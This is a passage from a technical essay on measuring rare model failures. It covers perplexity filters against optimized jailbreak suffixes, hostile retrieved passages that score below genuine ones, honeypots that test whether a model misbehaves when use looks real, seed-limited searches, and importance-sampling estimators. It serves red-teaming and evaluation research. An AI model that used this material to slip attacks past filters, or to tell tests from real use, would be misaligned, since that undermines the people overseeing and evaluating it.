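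Al-Lawati and colleagues measured perplexity per character because perplexity per token can be misleading for rare scripts. A tokenizer may split one rare character into several pieces, and the later pieces are easy to predict from the first. This lowers the average, so an unreadable string can get a deceptively low score. Per character, the median perplexity was 1.9 for the human prompts and 3.6 for the diffusion prompts. At those values, a 200-character human prompt is about 10⁵⁵ times as probable as a diffusion prompt of the same length. They say that their estimates describe generic text from one diffusion model, not real deployment traffic.

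### Ordinary inputs that filters reject

Many messages from users also have high perplexity. Alon and Kamfonas found it in short messages with code, mathematics, misspellings, unusual symbols or languages other than English. NVIDIA warns that both of its rules will produce significantly more false positives on code and non-English text, and the Gemini study also lists web addresses.

A single typing error can push a harmless sentence over a perplexity filter's threshold. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports GPT-2 perplexities of 136.60 for "This film is good" and 1,044.97 for "This film is goodd". The second figure exceeds 997, the threshold that worked best for Alon and Kamfonas, who also used GPT-2. Longer messages with a typing error are less likely to be flagged by a whole-prompt filter, because the other tokens dilute the error, but a windowed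 filter removes much of that protection.

Hostile passages in pasted documents can have lower perplexity than genuine ones, the reverse of what a perplexity filter relies on. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) tested hostile passages that a language model had written for a system to retrieve and read with a user's question. In a collection of financial texts, average perplexity was 20.1 for the genuine passages and 11.4 for the hostile ones. A randomly chosen hostile passage scored higher than a randomly chosen genuine one only about 20% of the time. The genuine passages also varied far more, with a standard deviation of 13.9 against 1.9, so a filter strict enough to catch the hostile passages would have removed most of the genuine ones first.

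Even a low false-positive rate matters when attacks are rare. If a service receives a billion inputs a day and ten of them contain an optimized suffix, a filter that catches all ten but wrongly rejects one ordinary input in a thousand would reject about a million ordinary inputs a day. The false-positive rate also depends on the sample. The 6.3% and 8.9% figures above come from AlpacaEval, a set of clean test instructions, and a filter might do considerably worse on real messages with pasted logs and typing errors. Alon and Kamfonas wanted data that better reflected real interactions.

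False positives cause a different problem when the filter serves as a naturalness constraint on a search. The search then excludes inputs that the filter rejects, although users can still send them. Suppose that 5% of real inputs would fail the filter because they contain code or a rare language, and that the model mishandles one in 1,000 of these but only one in 100,000 of the rest. The deployment failure rate is then about 6 in 100,000. A tester who measured only inputs that pass the filter would get a rate of 1 in 100,000 and miss the largest source of failures.

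### What a pass establishes

Even when a threshold passes 99.9% of natural text, the chance that a passing prompt is natural can be close to zero. In the rough count given earlier, about 10²⁶ of the 10⁹⁰ possible 20-token strings were natural. If a filter rejected all but one in 10³⁰ of the unnatural strings, about 10⁶⁰ of them would still pass, outnumbering the natural ones by 10³⁴ to one.

Passing a perplexity filter shows that the scorer did not reject the input as gibberish. An input passes Boreiko and colleagues' filter if no eight-token window has an average surprise above the limit, which still allows windows with a probability of around 10⁻³² given their first token. Being typical of what users send is a much stronger requirement, and even very probable text can fail to meet it.

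Testers could learn more from the same scores by comparing them with scores for logged prompts. If the searched prompts cluster just below the threshold while nearly all logged prompts score far lower, a classifier could separate the two groups by perplexity alone, even though both pass the filter. The median of 36,045 suggests that the adapted suffixes could be distinguished from logged prompts in this way.

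## Why a realistic-looking prompt can still be unrepresentative

A search can return a prompt that has average perplexity for the log, that a classifier can't distinguish from logged prompts, and that a judge thinks a user could have written. Even if the prompt passes every such test, it's possible that no user will ever send it, and the model may stop producing the harmful output if a single digit in the prompt changes.

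A honeypot is a test that gives a model an opportunity to misbehave in what looks like real use. Roger (2025), who works at Anthropic, wants honeypots to contain only inputs that could cause trouble with ordinary users. In *An actually good realism constraint for honeypots using seeds*, he argues that neither requiring inputs to look realistic nor requiring them to be likely achieves this, and he proposes a remedy.

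### A timestamp chosen from many

AI agents often read logs with timestamps recorded to the millisecond. Suppose a log has ten timestamps, and the last three digits of each could be anything from 000 to 999. The log then has 10³⁰ possible versions, all equally probable and equally ordinary to a reader. Suppose also that one version in 10¹² makes the agent do something harmful. A deployment that handles a million such logs has about a one-in-a-million chance of including a harmful version. But a search that can set the timestamps needs to find only one of the 10¹⁸ harmful versions, and any of them would look normal.

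A minimum probability strict enough to exclude the harmful versions would also exclude every real log, because no version has a probability above 10⁻³⁰. A perplexity threshold has the same problem, since nearly all versions have similar perplexity.

The harmful timestamps are a conjecture. Roger says he would not be shocked if they existed, because image classifiers can fail on tiny, carefully chosen changes to a picture. The success of suffix searches makes such timestamps more plausible for language models, but those searches can use the whole vocabulary, and a search limited to digits has far fewer options.

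### Likely inputs and typical inputs

The surprise of an input x, measured in bits, is −log₂ p(x). An input with a probability of one half has a surprise of 1 bit, and each halving of the probability adds another bit. Entropy, which Beyer and colleagues maximized for a reply's first token, is the average surprise of draws from a distribution. The ten timestamps have an entropy of about 100 bits, because each takes one of 1,000 equally likely values and contributes about 10 bits.

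When entropy is high, the most likely input can be very unlike typical inputs. Suppose writing a message takes 100 independent choices, and for each one users pick a common option 90% of the time and a rare one 10%.

| Message | Probability of one such message | Surprise | Share of all messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rare options | 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 15 bits | 0.003% |
| Exactly 10 rare options | 7.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 47 bits | 13% |

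The message with no rare options is about 3.5 billion times as probable as any particular message with ten rare options. Yet about 94% of messages contain between 5 and 15 rare options, and only one in 38,000 contains none.

The typical set consists of the inputs whose surprise is close to the entropy. For a sequence of N independent choices, each with entropy H, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, give the condition as

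| −(1/N) · log p(x₁, …, x_N) − H | ≤ ε

where ε is a small tolerance. In the example, H is 0.47 bits per choice, and a tolerance of 0.16 admits the messages with 5 to 15 rare options.

Nalisnick and colleagues wanted to explain why an image model trained on pictures of things like frogs and ships gave a higher likelihood to pictures of house numbers than to its own training pictures, even though it never generated anything that looked like a house number. They proposed a test that rejects inputs whose likelihood is too high as well as those whose likelihood is too low. Lower perplexity means higher likelihood, so a search that keeps lowering a prompt's perplexity can overshoot and produce text blander than what users write.

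*BLOOM-WILT*, an automated auditing method, revises the simulated user's messages from round to round and also steers the target model's replies. The steering shows that high probability is weak evidence that text is representative, though it shows this for replies and not for prompts. The method mixes the target model's next-token probabilities with those the same model gives when told to show an unwanted behavior, and it excludes tokens whose original probability is below a floor. For Qwen3.5-4B, this steering raised the average score for encouraging self-harm to 99.5%, from 51% when the tester kept the best of several ordinary attempts. The steered replies were fluent and also more probable under the unmodified model, with an average of about 37% per token compared with 28%. However, the 99.5% score does not measure how often the model would give such replies without steering.

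Requiring inputs to be typical would not rule out the chosen timestamps either. All 10³⁰ versions of the log are equally surprising, so all of them are in the typical set. Nalisnick and colleagues acknowledge that their test can fail when the suspicious inputs come from a distribution whose typical set lies inside the model's own, which is more likely when entropy is high. The test also works best on batches. According to *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020), nobody had yet managed to use typicality to judge single inputs from general distributions, partly because the typical set is hard to define outside simple cases.

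### A request with a probability of 2⁻³⁰

Short prompts with no timestamps have the same problem. Roger showed several AdvBench requests to davinci-002, an OpenAI model without chat training, and found that it assigned another request from the benchmark a probability on the order of 2⁻³⁰, or about one in a billion.

A million inputs is about 2²⁰. Even if every one of them were a request of this kind, the expected number of copies of that exact string would be

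2²⁰ × 2⁻³⁰ = 2⁻¹⁰ ≈ 1/1,000

so the chance of seeing it at all is about one in a thousand. With a billion such requests, the chance would be about 63%.

Whether the failure matters depends on how many similar inputs also fail. Suppose a request has 2²⁰ possible wordings, each with a probability of 2⁻³⁰. Together they make up one input in 1,024, so a deployment of 2²⁰ inputs will include about a thousand of them. There will be about a thousand failures if the model fails on every wording, but probably none if it fails only on the one the search found. The found prompt looks the same and has the same probability in both cases. Rahn and colleagues raise a similar objection to searches over single prompts, so they search over groups of similar queries.

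A tester can check for this by varying the prompt the search found. For the agent log, the tester can draw new random timestamps and run the target model again. If none of 300 new versions fails, the failure rate among versions of that log is probably below 1%, and the original was a rare exception. If most of them fail, the specific timestamps were irrelevant. The check doesn't measure how often users send such logs. For ordinary requests, the tester also needs rewordings that resemble the ones users would choose.

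### Limiting the search to as many seeds as inputs

Roger proposes limiting how many inputs the search can choose from. The tester first trains a language model to imitate benign users. The model picks each token using a sequence of random numbers set by a starting number, called a seed, so the same seed always gives the same text. If the deployment will receive N inputs, the search may use only the texts generated from seeds 1 to N.

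The rule limits selection, which can also be measured in bits. Picking one input out of M random draws takes log₂ M bits of selection. A log with random timestamps might have 100 bits of surprise and no selection, but picking it out of 10¹² versions because it causes a failure adds about 40 bits of selection without changing the surprise. A deployment of a million inputs provides about 20 bits without any search, because its worst input is the worst of a million draws. The seed limit holds the search to the same 20 bits, however surprising each input is.

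If the simulator is perfect and R is the deployment failure rate, the chance that at least one of the N seeds gives a failure is 1 − (1 − R)ᴺ, the same as the chance of at least one failure in deployment. With a million inputs, that chance is almost 100% for a failure that happens once in 100,000 inputs, 63% for one in a million, and 0.1% for one in a billion. But the seeds and the deployment inputs are separate samples, so for a failure rate of one in a million, only one of the two will contain a failure almost half the time.

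No search can succeed if none of the N texts causes a failure, so the chance of success is at most N · R. If R were 5 × 10⁻⁸, a search over a million seeds would succeed at most 5% of the time. A success is fairly strong evidence that R is higher than that, and an attack success rate can't provide such evidence. Roger writes that people now argue endlessly about whether the examples posted online are cherry-picked. He hopes a common scale would also let people compare searches and hold contests to find the least cherry-picked failure.

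The limit holds only if the tester counts every choice. Trying 1,000 versions of the simulator adds about 10 bits of selection, and so does sampling 1,000 replies to each input and keeping the worst. Either would raise the upper bound on the chance of success from N · R to 1,000 · N · R.

### Splitting the seed

Searching over seeds is hard because a tester can't tell from a seed's number what text it will produce. Seed 500 might produce a question about tax and seed 501 a poem, so the tester may have to generate all million inputs to find the promising ones. Roger's shortcut is to split the seed into two, each from 1 to 1,000. The first determines the first half of the input, and the second determines how the simulator continues it. There are still a million combinations, or 20 bits of selection.

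The tester can now generate the 1,000 first halves, have a person or a language model pick the most promising one, and generate its 1,000 continuations. This takes 2,000 half-inputs and 1,000 runs of the target model, whereas testing every seed would take a million of each. Trying the ten most promising first halves would still take only 10,000 runs.

The million inputs are no longer independent, because they share 1,000 openings. Suppose the model fails whenever an input opens in a way that one user in 100,000 would choose. In a deployment of a million inputs, this failure would almost certainly occur, about ten times on average. The split-seed set has only a 1% chance of containing such an opening, but if it does, all 1,000 continuations of that opening fail. The average number of failures is ten in both cases, but the search will usually find none. Roger's claim that the distribution stays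 really close to that of the deployment is true of each input individually, but not of the million together.

Splitting the seeds therefore weakens the evidence from a failed search but doesn't change the strength of the evidence from a successful one. The ceiling of N · R comes from adding up the failure probabilities of the million combinations, so it holds whether or not they are independent.

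The shortcut also relies on someone recognizing a promising opening. If the failure depends on a detail in the second half that could follow any opening, a tester who explores one opening sees only 1,000 of the million chances.

Roger's general version allows any number of switches between seeds. The simulator generates a chosen number of tokens with one seed, then changes to another. A tester could switch seeds only where the next token would lead away from the failure. Each switch requires selecting a position as well as a seed. Choosing among 64 positions and 16 seeds takes 6 + 4 = 10 bits of selection, so a limit of 20 bits would allow two such switches.

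To assign a single number to a whole sequence, Roger suggests writing the seeds and lengths in binary, putting a 2 between them, and reading the result in base 3. He adds that getting this exactly right doesn't matter. That is correct for the ceiling on success, since at most N sequences can have numbers up to N under any encoding that gives each sequence its own number. But the choice of encoding does matter for comparing searches. A plain seed of one million has 20 binary digits, which read as more than a billion in base 3, so this encoding would give an ordinary seed a number over a thousand times too large.

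As a baseline, Roger suggests working out which seed would have produced an existing attack. For an optimized suffix, the seed number would be enormous. If the simulator gave a 20-token suffix a perplexity of 1,500, roughly what *DiffusionAttacker* reported for GCG's prompts, the suffix's surprise would be about 211 bits, compared with a budget of 20 bits. This overstates the selection needed to find some working suffix, because many different suffixes work, but the gap is very large.

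### How accurate the simulated users must be

All of these guarantees concern the failure rate on simulated inputs, R_sim. If the simulator never writes a failing input more than c times as often as users do, then

R ≥ R_sim / c

If c is 1,000, a failure that occurs once in a million simulated inputs might occur only once in a billion real ones. Roger assumes that the simulator captures the input distribution perfectly, which he calls "somewhat unrealistic, but it's probably fine". His proposal includes no experiment, and no later work seems to have tested the seed limit or answered the argument for it, though there is some evidence on how good simulators are.

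*Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little* describes generators made from base models, which have had no chat training. The generators wrote prompts from short descriptions of WildChat prompts, and Claude Opus 4.5 tried to pick the real prompt from each pair of real and generated ones. They fooled it much more often than Claude Haiku 4.5 did when asked to write realistic prompts. All of them did worse on 45 requests that one of the researchers had sent to a coding agent, which is closer to the timestamp case. Giving an auditing agent access to one of the generators raised the rate at which the agent's opening messages fooled a judge from 23% to 47%, but its full conversations were no harder to tell from real ones.

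In the single-prompt tests, each description came from a real prompt, so the generators did not have to choose the topics. A simulator for a seed search must also produce each topic as often as users raise it.

Timestamps could be a particular weakness if the simulator is a chat model. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that a model prompted for a random whole number from 1 to 100 returned 42 in 78% of 200 calls. When the prompt ruled out 42, it returned 37 in 52% of calls. A simulator that generated milliseconds this way would try few of the 1,000 possible values and miss most failures that depend on a specific millisecond. The tester could avoid this by using ordinary code to draw the numbers.

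For agents, the simulator must also imitate what tools return. Williams and colleagues tested this on coding sessions of OpenAI employees. One model wrote the tool results, and another judged which continuation of a session was real and which was simulated. At first, the second model mistook the simulated version for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the simulator could consult the original session, a matching copy of the code, past tool results and read-only network services. Few outside testers would have access to all of these.

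A simulator can score 50% and still not be accurate enough for rare failures. Suppose it reproduces 99% of traffic faithfully and leaves out the strangest 1%. Even the best possible classifier could then tell real prompts from simulated ones only about 50.5% of the time, yet every failure could be in the missing 1%.

Williams and colleagues' main method replays the beginnings of recorded conversations and has the new model write the next reply, which avoids simulating users. They point out that a failure that happens once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear among a million replayed ones. It probably wouldn't occur in a deployment of a million conversations either, but it would occur about a hundred times in a deployment of a billion. A seed search could add to replay here, because about 32,000 first halves and 32,000 second halves make a billion combinations, and the tester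 would need to run only a small fraction of them. But the simulator would have to produce very rare kinds of input at the right frequency, and a log of a million conversations contains few or no examples of them to learn from.

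## Weighting failures by how often users would send the input

The seed limit restricts which inputs a search can choose. Importance sampling leaves the search unrestricted and corrects the results afterward, weighting each failure by how often users would send the input that caused it.

The deployment failure rate R is the sum of p(x)·f(x) over all inputs. Let q(x) be the proposal distribution, the probability that one draw from the search gives input x. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

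R = Σₓ p(x) · f(x) = Σₓ q(x) · [p(x) / q(x)] · f(x)

The right-hand side is an average over inputs drawn from the search. So the tester can draw n inputs from q, run the target model once on each, set yᵢ to 1 if response i is a failure and to 0 otherwise, and compute

R̂ = (1/n) · Σᵢ w(xᵢ) · yᵢ, with w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

Here w(x) is the importance weight. If the search produces an input a million times as often as users do, that input gets a weight of one millionth. Averaged over many repetitions, R̂ equals R, as long as the search has some chance of producing every user input on which the model can fail.

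The choice of q determines how much R̂ varies from run to run. For a model that always picks its top token, the best q samples only failing inputs, with probability proportional to p(x). Every weight then equals R, so a single draw gives the right answer. Angell and colleagues state the equivalent result for sampling responses. This q is the posterior over prompts given that the model fails, and computing its probabilities requires R, which the tester is trying to find.

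### From a 90% success rate to one in 100,000

Suppose that 90% of the inputs a search produces make the model fail. Strings that users almost never send account for 89 of those percentage points and have a weight of 10⁻⁹. The last percentage point consists of ordinary-looking requests with a weight of 10⁻³. The estimate is then

0.89 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵

or one failure in 100,000 inputs. The strings cause 89 of every 90 failures the search finds but contribute less than a ten-thousandth of the estimate.

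In a run of 1,000 samples, about ten will be ordinary-looking requests, and those ten account for nearly all of the estimate. Their number varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 3, so the estimate has a standard error of about 31%. Most runs would give an estimate between 4 and 17 failures per million inputs. Even so, this method needs far fewer samples than a forward test, which would take about a million draws to be equally precise.

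Smaller runs can be very inaccurate. With 100 samples, there is a 37% chance that none of the ordinary-looking requests appears, in which case the estimate is about 0.9 × 10⁻⁹, roughly 11,000 times too low.

Testers often check for this kind of trouble with the effective sample size,

ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

which, as *Advances in Importance Sampling* (2021) explains, runs from 1, when a single sample has all the weight, to the full number of samples, when all weights are equal. For the roughly 900 failures in the run of 1,000, it comes to about 10, which correctly shows how few inputs matter. In the unlucky run of 100, however, all of the roughly 90 failures have the same weight, so the effective sample size is a perfect 90. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, warn that this number can stay high when the samples have missed whole kinds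 of failure.

A mistake by the judge can distort the estimate even more. If the search can produce everything that users send, its weights average 1, so the 10% of inputs that did not fail must have an average weight of about 10. If the judge wrongly marked one of them as a failure, that would add about 10/1,000, or 1%, to an estimate that should be 0.001%. The tester can avoid this by limiting the search to suspicious kinds of input, but the estimate then leaves out failures on all other inputs.

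### How many samples the correction needs

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) proved in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that, in a fairly general setting, an accurate estimate takes about exp(D) samples. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the sampling distribution from the one the tester wants to learn about, which here is the distribution of failing inputs in deployment. The requirement is fairly sharp on a logarithmic scale.

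In the worked example, the ordinary-looking requests make up nearly all failing inputs in deployment but only 1% of what the search produces, so exp(D) is about 100. This is why 1,000 samples gave a usable estimate and 100 often did not.

For text, D adds up over tokens. Suppose a search gives each token of a typical failing user message a probability about 2.7 times too low, which adds 1 to D per token. A 20-token message then requires e²⁰ samples, or about 500 million, and a 70-token message requires about 10³⁰. A search therefore has to match the wording of real failing messages very closely before weighting can correct the remaining difference.

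### A test with known answers

Wu and Hilton tested importance sampling over inputs in a setting where they could check the estimates. They used transformers with one, two and four layers, tiny by current standards, and defined eight input distributions by formula. These included hexadecimal characters, Spanish tokens, English words, and imitations of Python code and of someone screaming in capital letters. Inputs were 21 to 34 tokens long.

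Wu and Hilton tested methods for estimating the probability of a failure, which they defined as the model's top choice for the next token being a particular target token. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on 2³² random inputs, about 4.3 billion, from each distribution. They then picked up to 256 target tokens per distribution with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method could use roughly 2¹⁶ model calls, about 65,000, so ordinary sampling would almost always have given an estimate of zero.

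Two of the four methods use importance sampling. Both raise the probability of inputs that give the target token a high logit, the raw score that a model converts into a probability. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) changes the distribution at each position i separately:

qᵢ(xᵢ) ∝ pᵢ(xᵢ) · exp( sᵢ(xᵢ) / T )

Here sᵢ(xᵢ) is a gradient-based estimate of how much putting token xᵢ at position i raises the target's logit on average. The temperature T controls how strongly the method favors tokens with high scores. ITGIS draws a batch of inputs, updates the scores, draws the next batch from the new distribution, and averages the estimates from all batches. The weights are easy to compute because p and q are both products over positions.

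Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) scores the whole input at once, so it can find combinations of tokens that only work together:

q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp( M(x) / T )

where M(x) is the target's logit. To draw from this distribution, MHIS takes a random walk through inputs. Each step adapts GCG's token swap: it picks a random position, uses the gradient to propose a replacement token, and accepts or rejects the change by a rule that makes the walk visit inputs in proportion to q(x). Unlike GCG, the walk takes p(x) into account at every step, so it prefers likely inputs among those that work equally well.

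The other two methods need no failing example. Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) records the model's internal activations just before the output step for 2¹⁶ random inputs. It separates the part of each activation along one direction that matters for the target from the rest. It treats the two parts as independent, so it can combine every first part with every second part to make 2³² artificial activations. It then reports the share that would produce the target. Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD) fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit, then uses the curve to calculate how often the target's logit would be the highest.

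The table gives each method's average loss, where lower is better. The last row is the best single guess for all targets, which stands in for ordinary sampling.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |

For a true probability r and an estimate r̂, the loss is r/r̂ − ln(r/r̂) − 1, which penalizes underestimates more than overestimates. A method would get a loss of 1.5 if every estimate were about four times too low, or about 11 times too high. So even the best methods were often wrong by a large factor.

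Both importance-sampling methods beat QLD on average, and GLD was barely better than the constant guess. ITGIS did best on the smallest model and MHIS on the larger two. Wu and Hilton think this is because larger models depend more on interactions between tokens, which ITGIS ignores. Individual results varied a lot, though. For example, QLD beat both importance-sampling methods on the one-layer model with Spanish tokens.

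### How the ranking depends on the scoring

Methods often returned an estimate of exactly zero, for which this loss is infinite. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates with the formula a·r̂ᶜ + b before scoring them, fitting a, b and c using the true probabilities of other targets. A company with a deployed model wouldn't have those true probabilities.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the test with a loss that stays finite when the estimate is zero and needs no such adjustment. ITGIS and MHIS frequently found no failing input for the rarest targets and returned zero. QLD never returned zero, but it overestimated, especially for the rarest targets.

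Their own method looks for failing activations in stages. It discards the activations furthest from producing the target, copies and slightly changes the rest, and repeats until the target appears. Multiplying the shares that survive each stage gives the estimate, so a one-in-a-million event might become six stages, each with a one-in-ten chance. Under a loss that treats overestimates and underestimates about equally, the staged method beat every other method on the one- and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. QLD did better under losses that penalize underestimates heavily, so a tester who fears missing a catastrophe might reasonably prefer it even though it is less accurate.

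Methods that work on activations may count activations that no text can produce, a problem that importance sampling over inputs avoids. The "true" probabilities are also uncertain when failures are rare. At a probability of 10⁻⁹, 2³² samples contain only about four failures, so the "true" value has a standard error of about 48%.

Neither study used inputs that resemble user messages. The tokens in each input are independent, so even the English distribution yields sequences like "is invent School not found". Independence also makes p(x) a product of known probabilities, and a tester has no such formula for real traffic. Each failure is a single output token from a model that always picks the most likely token. Wu and Hilton point out that a developer worried about a single token could filter it out, and that the failures people fear involve long responses or actions in the world.

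### What is missing for real prompts

According to Wu and Hilton, any red-teaming method can become an importance-sampling method if the tester can compute the ratio p(x)/q(x). For most backward searches, nobody can compute q(x), the probability that the search produces x. For GCG, the tester would have to add up the probabilities of every sequence of 500 random rounds that ends in a particular suffix. If an attacking model reasons before it writes a prompt, the sum has to include every line of reasoning that could lead to that prompt. Running the search many times and counting doesn't help either, because hardly any prompt would come up twice.

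Searches that train a left-to-right language model to write prompts are an exception. The log-probabilities of a prompt's tokens add up to log q(x), so the tester can compute the weight's denominator for every sample. This applies to the investigators trained by Li and colleagues, provided the tester keeps every prompt and not just the best of 25. *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* (2024) also qualifies. It trains a language model to produce attack prompts with probability proportional to a reward, then trains a fresh copy on the most successful prompts. The final distribution is therefore no longer proportional to the reward, but the tester can still compute each prompt's probability.

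In *Distribution Matching Evolutionary Algorithms for Rare Event Sampling*, Gideoni and Gal (2026) suggest a possible way to weight the results of searches that keep rewriting their best attempts. They interpret such a search as an approximate random walk, similar to the one in MHIS, that visits each text in proportion to a power of its reward. If this interpretation holds, a tester knows q(x) up to a constant. That is enough if the search also covers harmless inputs, because the constant cancels when the total weight of the failures is divided by the total weight of all samples. For the simplest searches, though, the interpretation assumes that the model is as likely to rewrite text A into text B as B into A. The reward also has no term for naturalness, so most samples might still be strings with negligible weights. Gideoni and Gal developed the method to make discoveries and did not test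 it on prompts that cause failures.

The numerator, p(x), has to come from a model of users, and good user models assign different probabilities to the same prompt. Naous and colleagues trained a smaller user model on the same WildChat messages as their main one. Its perplexity on new WildChat messages was 8.30, compared with 5.60 for the larger model. Over a 70-token message, the two probabilities would differ by a factor of nearly a trillion. The estimate of R may be off by much less, because a model that gives some prompts too little probability must give others too much. But when the estimate depends mostly on ten inputs, as in the worked example, that is too few for these errors to cancel reliably. The larger model's perplexity also rose to 14.92 on PRISM, a separate dataset of conversations, so weights fitted to one service's users may not suit another's.

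Weighting also cannot recover failures that the search never reaches. If q(x) is zero for some failures, the estimate will be too low on average, however many samples the tester draws. A standard safeguard is to draw some inputs from the user model. If a tenth of the samples come from the user model, no weight can exceed 10, and every failure has some chance of appearing. Angell and colleagues build a similar safeguard into their sampler for responses.

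The safeguard makes the estimate correct on average but does little to make a single run accurate. Suppose the search misses a kind of failure that occurs once in 100,000 inputs. Of 1,000 samples, about 100 come from the user model, so the chance of seeing that failure is about one in 1,000. If it does appear, it has a weight of 10 and adds 1 percentage point to the estimate, which is 1,000 times the failure's true rate.

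### Weights from a classifier

A tester can estimate the weight directly, without knowing p(x) or q(x). The method uses the same classifier that tests whether searched prompts resemble logged ones. Suppose the tester trains it on n_p logged prompts and n_q searched prompts, and let c(x) be its probability that prompt x came from the log. By Bayes' rule, an ideal classifier satisfies

p(x) / q(x) = [ c(x) / (1 − c(x)) ] · ( n_q / n_p )

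With equal numbers of each, a prompt that the classifier rates 1% likely to be from the log has a weight of about 0.01.

*Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024) derives the equal-numbers version for two sets of prompts, sorted by whether users gave a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. *E-valuator* (2025) uses the general version for records of agents' actions and gets useful ratios from a simple classifier and a few hundred examples. *How to Leverage Demonstration Data in Alignment for Large Language Model?* (2024) explains that people prefer this method to modeling the two distributions separately because, for text, the two models' errors accumulate when dividing one model's estimate by the other's.

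Rare failures are hard to weight because the log contains so few examples of them. In the worked example, the ordinary-looking requests that matter make up 1% of the search's output and one in 100,000 real inputs. If the classifier trains on 100,000 prompts from each source, its training data will include about 1,000 of these requests from the search and about one from the log. It has to learn a weight of 10⁻³ from that one prompt, and there is a 37% chance that the log sample contains none. The classifier improves on replaying the log only if it can generalize from broader features, such as topic, length or style, that many logged prompts share with the failing ones.

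Large weights are unreliable for the opposite reason. *Beyond IPS* (2026), which uses a classifier to compare advertising systems, notes that weights can become extreme when the classifier is confident that an example did not come from the system that supplied the data. With prompts, this would happen when a search occasionally returns one that looks exactly like ordinary chat. If the model fails on that prompt, a small error in the classifier's confidence can greatly change the estimate.

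### Twisted sequential Monte Carlo

Weighting complete prompts wastes computation, because the tester must generate a whole prompt before learning that its weight is negligible. Sequential Monte Carlo weights partial texts and spends more computation on the promising ones. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) adapted the method to language models. The paper used it to sample a model's responses, but the mathematics would also work for prompts written by a user model.

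Let p₀(s) be the probability that the user model writes prompt s, and let φ(s) be the chance that the target model fails on it. The quantity to estimate is

Z = Σₛ p₀(s) · φ(s)

which is the deployment failure rate if the user model is accurate. The sampler extends K partial prompts one token at a time. After each token it gives every partial prompt the weight

wₜ = [ p₀(sₜ | s₁, …, sₜ₋₁) / q(sₜ | s₁, …, sₜ₋₁) ] · [ ψₜ / ψₜ₋₁ ]

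The first factor is an importance weight for a single token. The second uses a twist function, ψ, which estimates from a partial prompt how likely the finished prompt is to cause a failure. The sampler then draws K partial prompts at random according to their weights, copying promising ones and dropping others. At the last token, φ(s) replaces ψ. The product of the average weights from all the steps is the estimate of Z.

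Because the last step uses the real outcome, a poor twist function makes the estimate noisier, but it is still correct on average. The ideal twist function would give the exact chance that a partial prompt ends in failure. One way to approximate it is to train a classifier to distinguish partial texts that end in the target behavior from ordinary ones, which is the density-ratio method again.

Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues also derive lower and upper bounds on log Z that hold on average over runs. The upper bound requires one exact sample from the distribution of failing texts. For prompts, a failing message from a real log could serve as that sample if the user model were accurate. If the sampler had been missing that kind of failure, the message would get a very large weight and push the upper bound well above the lower one. A company with even a few recorded incidents could use this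 gap to detect missing failures that the effective sample size doesn't reveal.

The method has trouble when failures are very rare or their cause comes late in the prompt. Yang and colleagues point out that learning the twist functions for a yes-or-no event requires examples of the event, which are hard to get when it is rare. If a failure depends on the last digit of a timestamp, no partial prompt is more promising than another until that digit appears, so the sampler would do little better than drawing complete prompts from the user model.

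Three later methods remove some of these requirements, although all three sample a model's responses, not the prompts that users send:

- *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) aims to make undesirable responses rarer, not to estimate how often they occur. It trains the proposal itself as a language model and works out the twist function by comparing it with the original model. Every sample then has a probability that a tester can compute.
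- Yang and colleagues adjust a model's weights until it produces the event more often, guided by a score that is available before any failure has occurred. For events rarer than one in ten million, in which a particular token appears in the response, they needed on average less than an 800th of the computation of ordinary sampling.
- Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, train no proposal. They group partial responses by the model's internal representations, then copy or drop responses so that each group gets about the same number, while keeping each group's total probability unchanged.

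The last approach looks especially convenient for prompts because the user model would generate all the text, so the tester would never need q(x). The tester would still need some signal that a half-written prompt is likely to lead to a failure. There seems to be no published test of any of these methods on prompts drawn from a user model or a log, so we don't know how well they would estimate a deployment failure rate.

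### Attackers copy what works

The main objection to weighting by user likelihood is that attackers don't send prompts at random. They look for inputs that work and copy the ones that others publish, so a prompt with negligible weight may become common within days. Wu and Hilton themselves give this as a reason to care about rare failures, since inputs that almost never occur in training can become much more likely when someone chooses them deliberately.

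A user model could give a common jailbreak far too little weight. The most common jailbreak in WildChat, a log of about a million conversations, appeared 3,903 times. If it had 555 tokens, the average for the jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues collected, a user model that had never seen it and gave it a perplexity of 5.6 would assign it a probability of about 10⁻⁴¹⁵.

Leaving out such users can lower the estimate considerably. In the earlier example with three groups of users, the deployment failure rate was about 56 in 100,000, but a tester who took p(x) from benign users alone would get 1 in 100,000, which is accurate only for those users.

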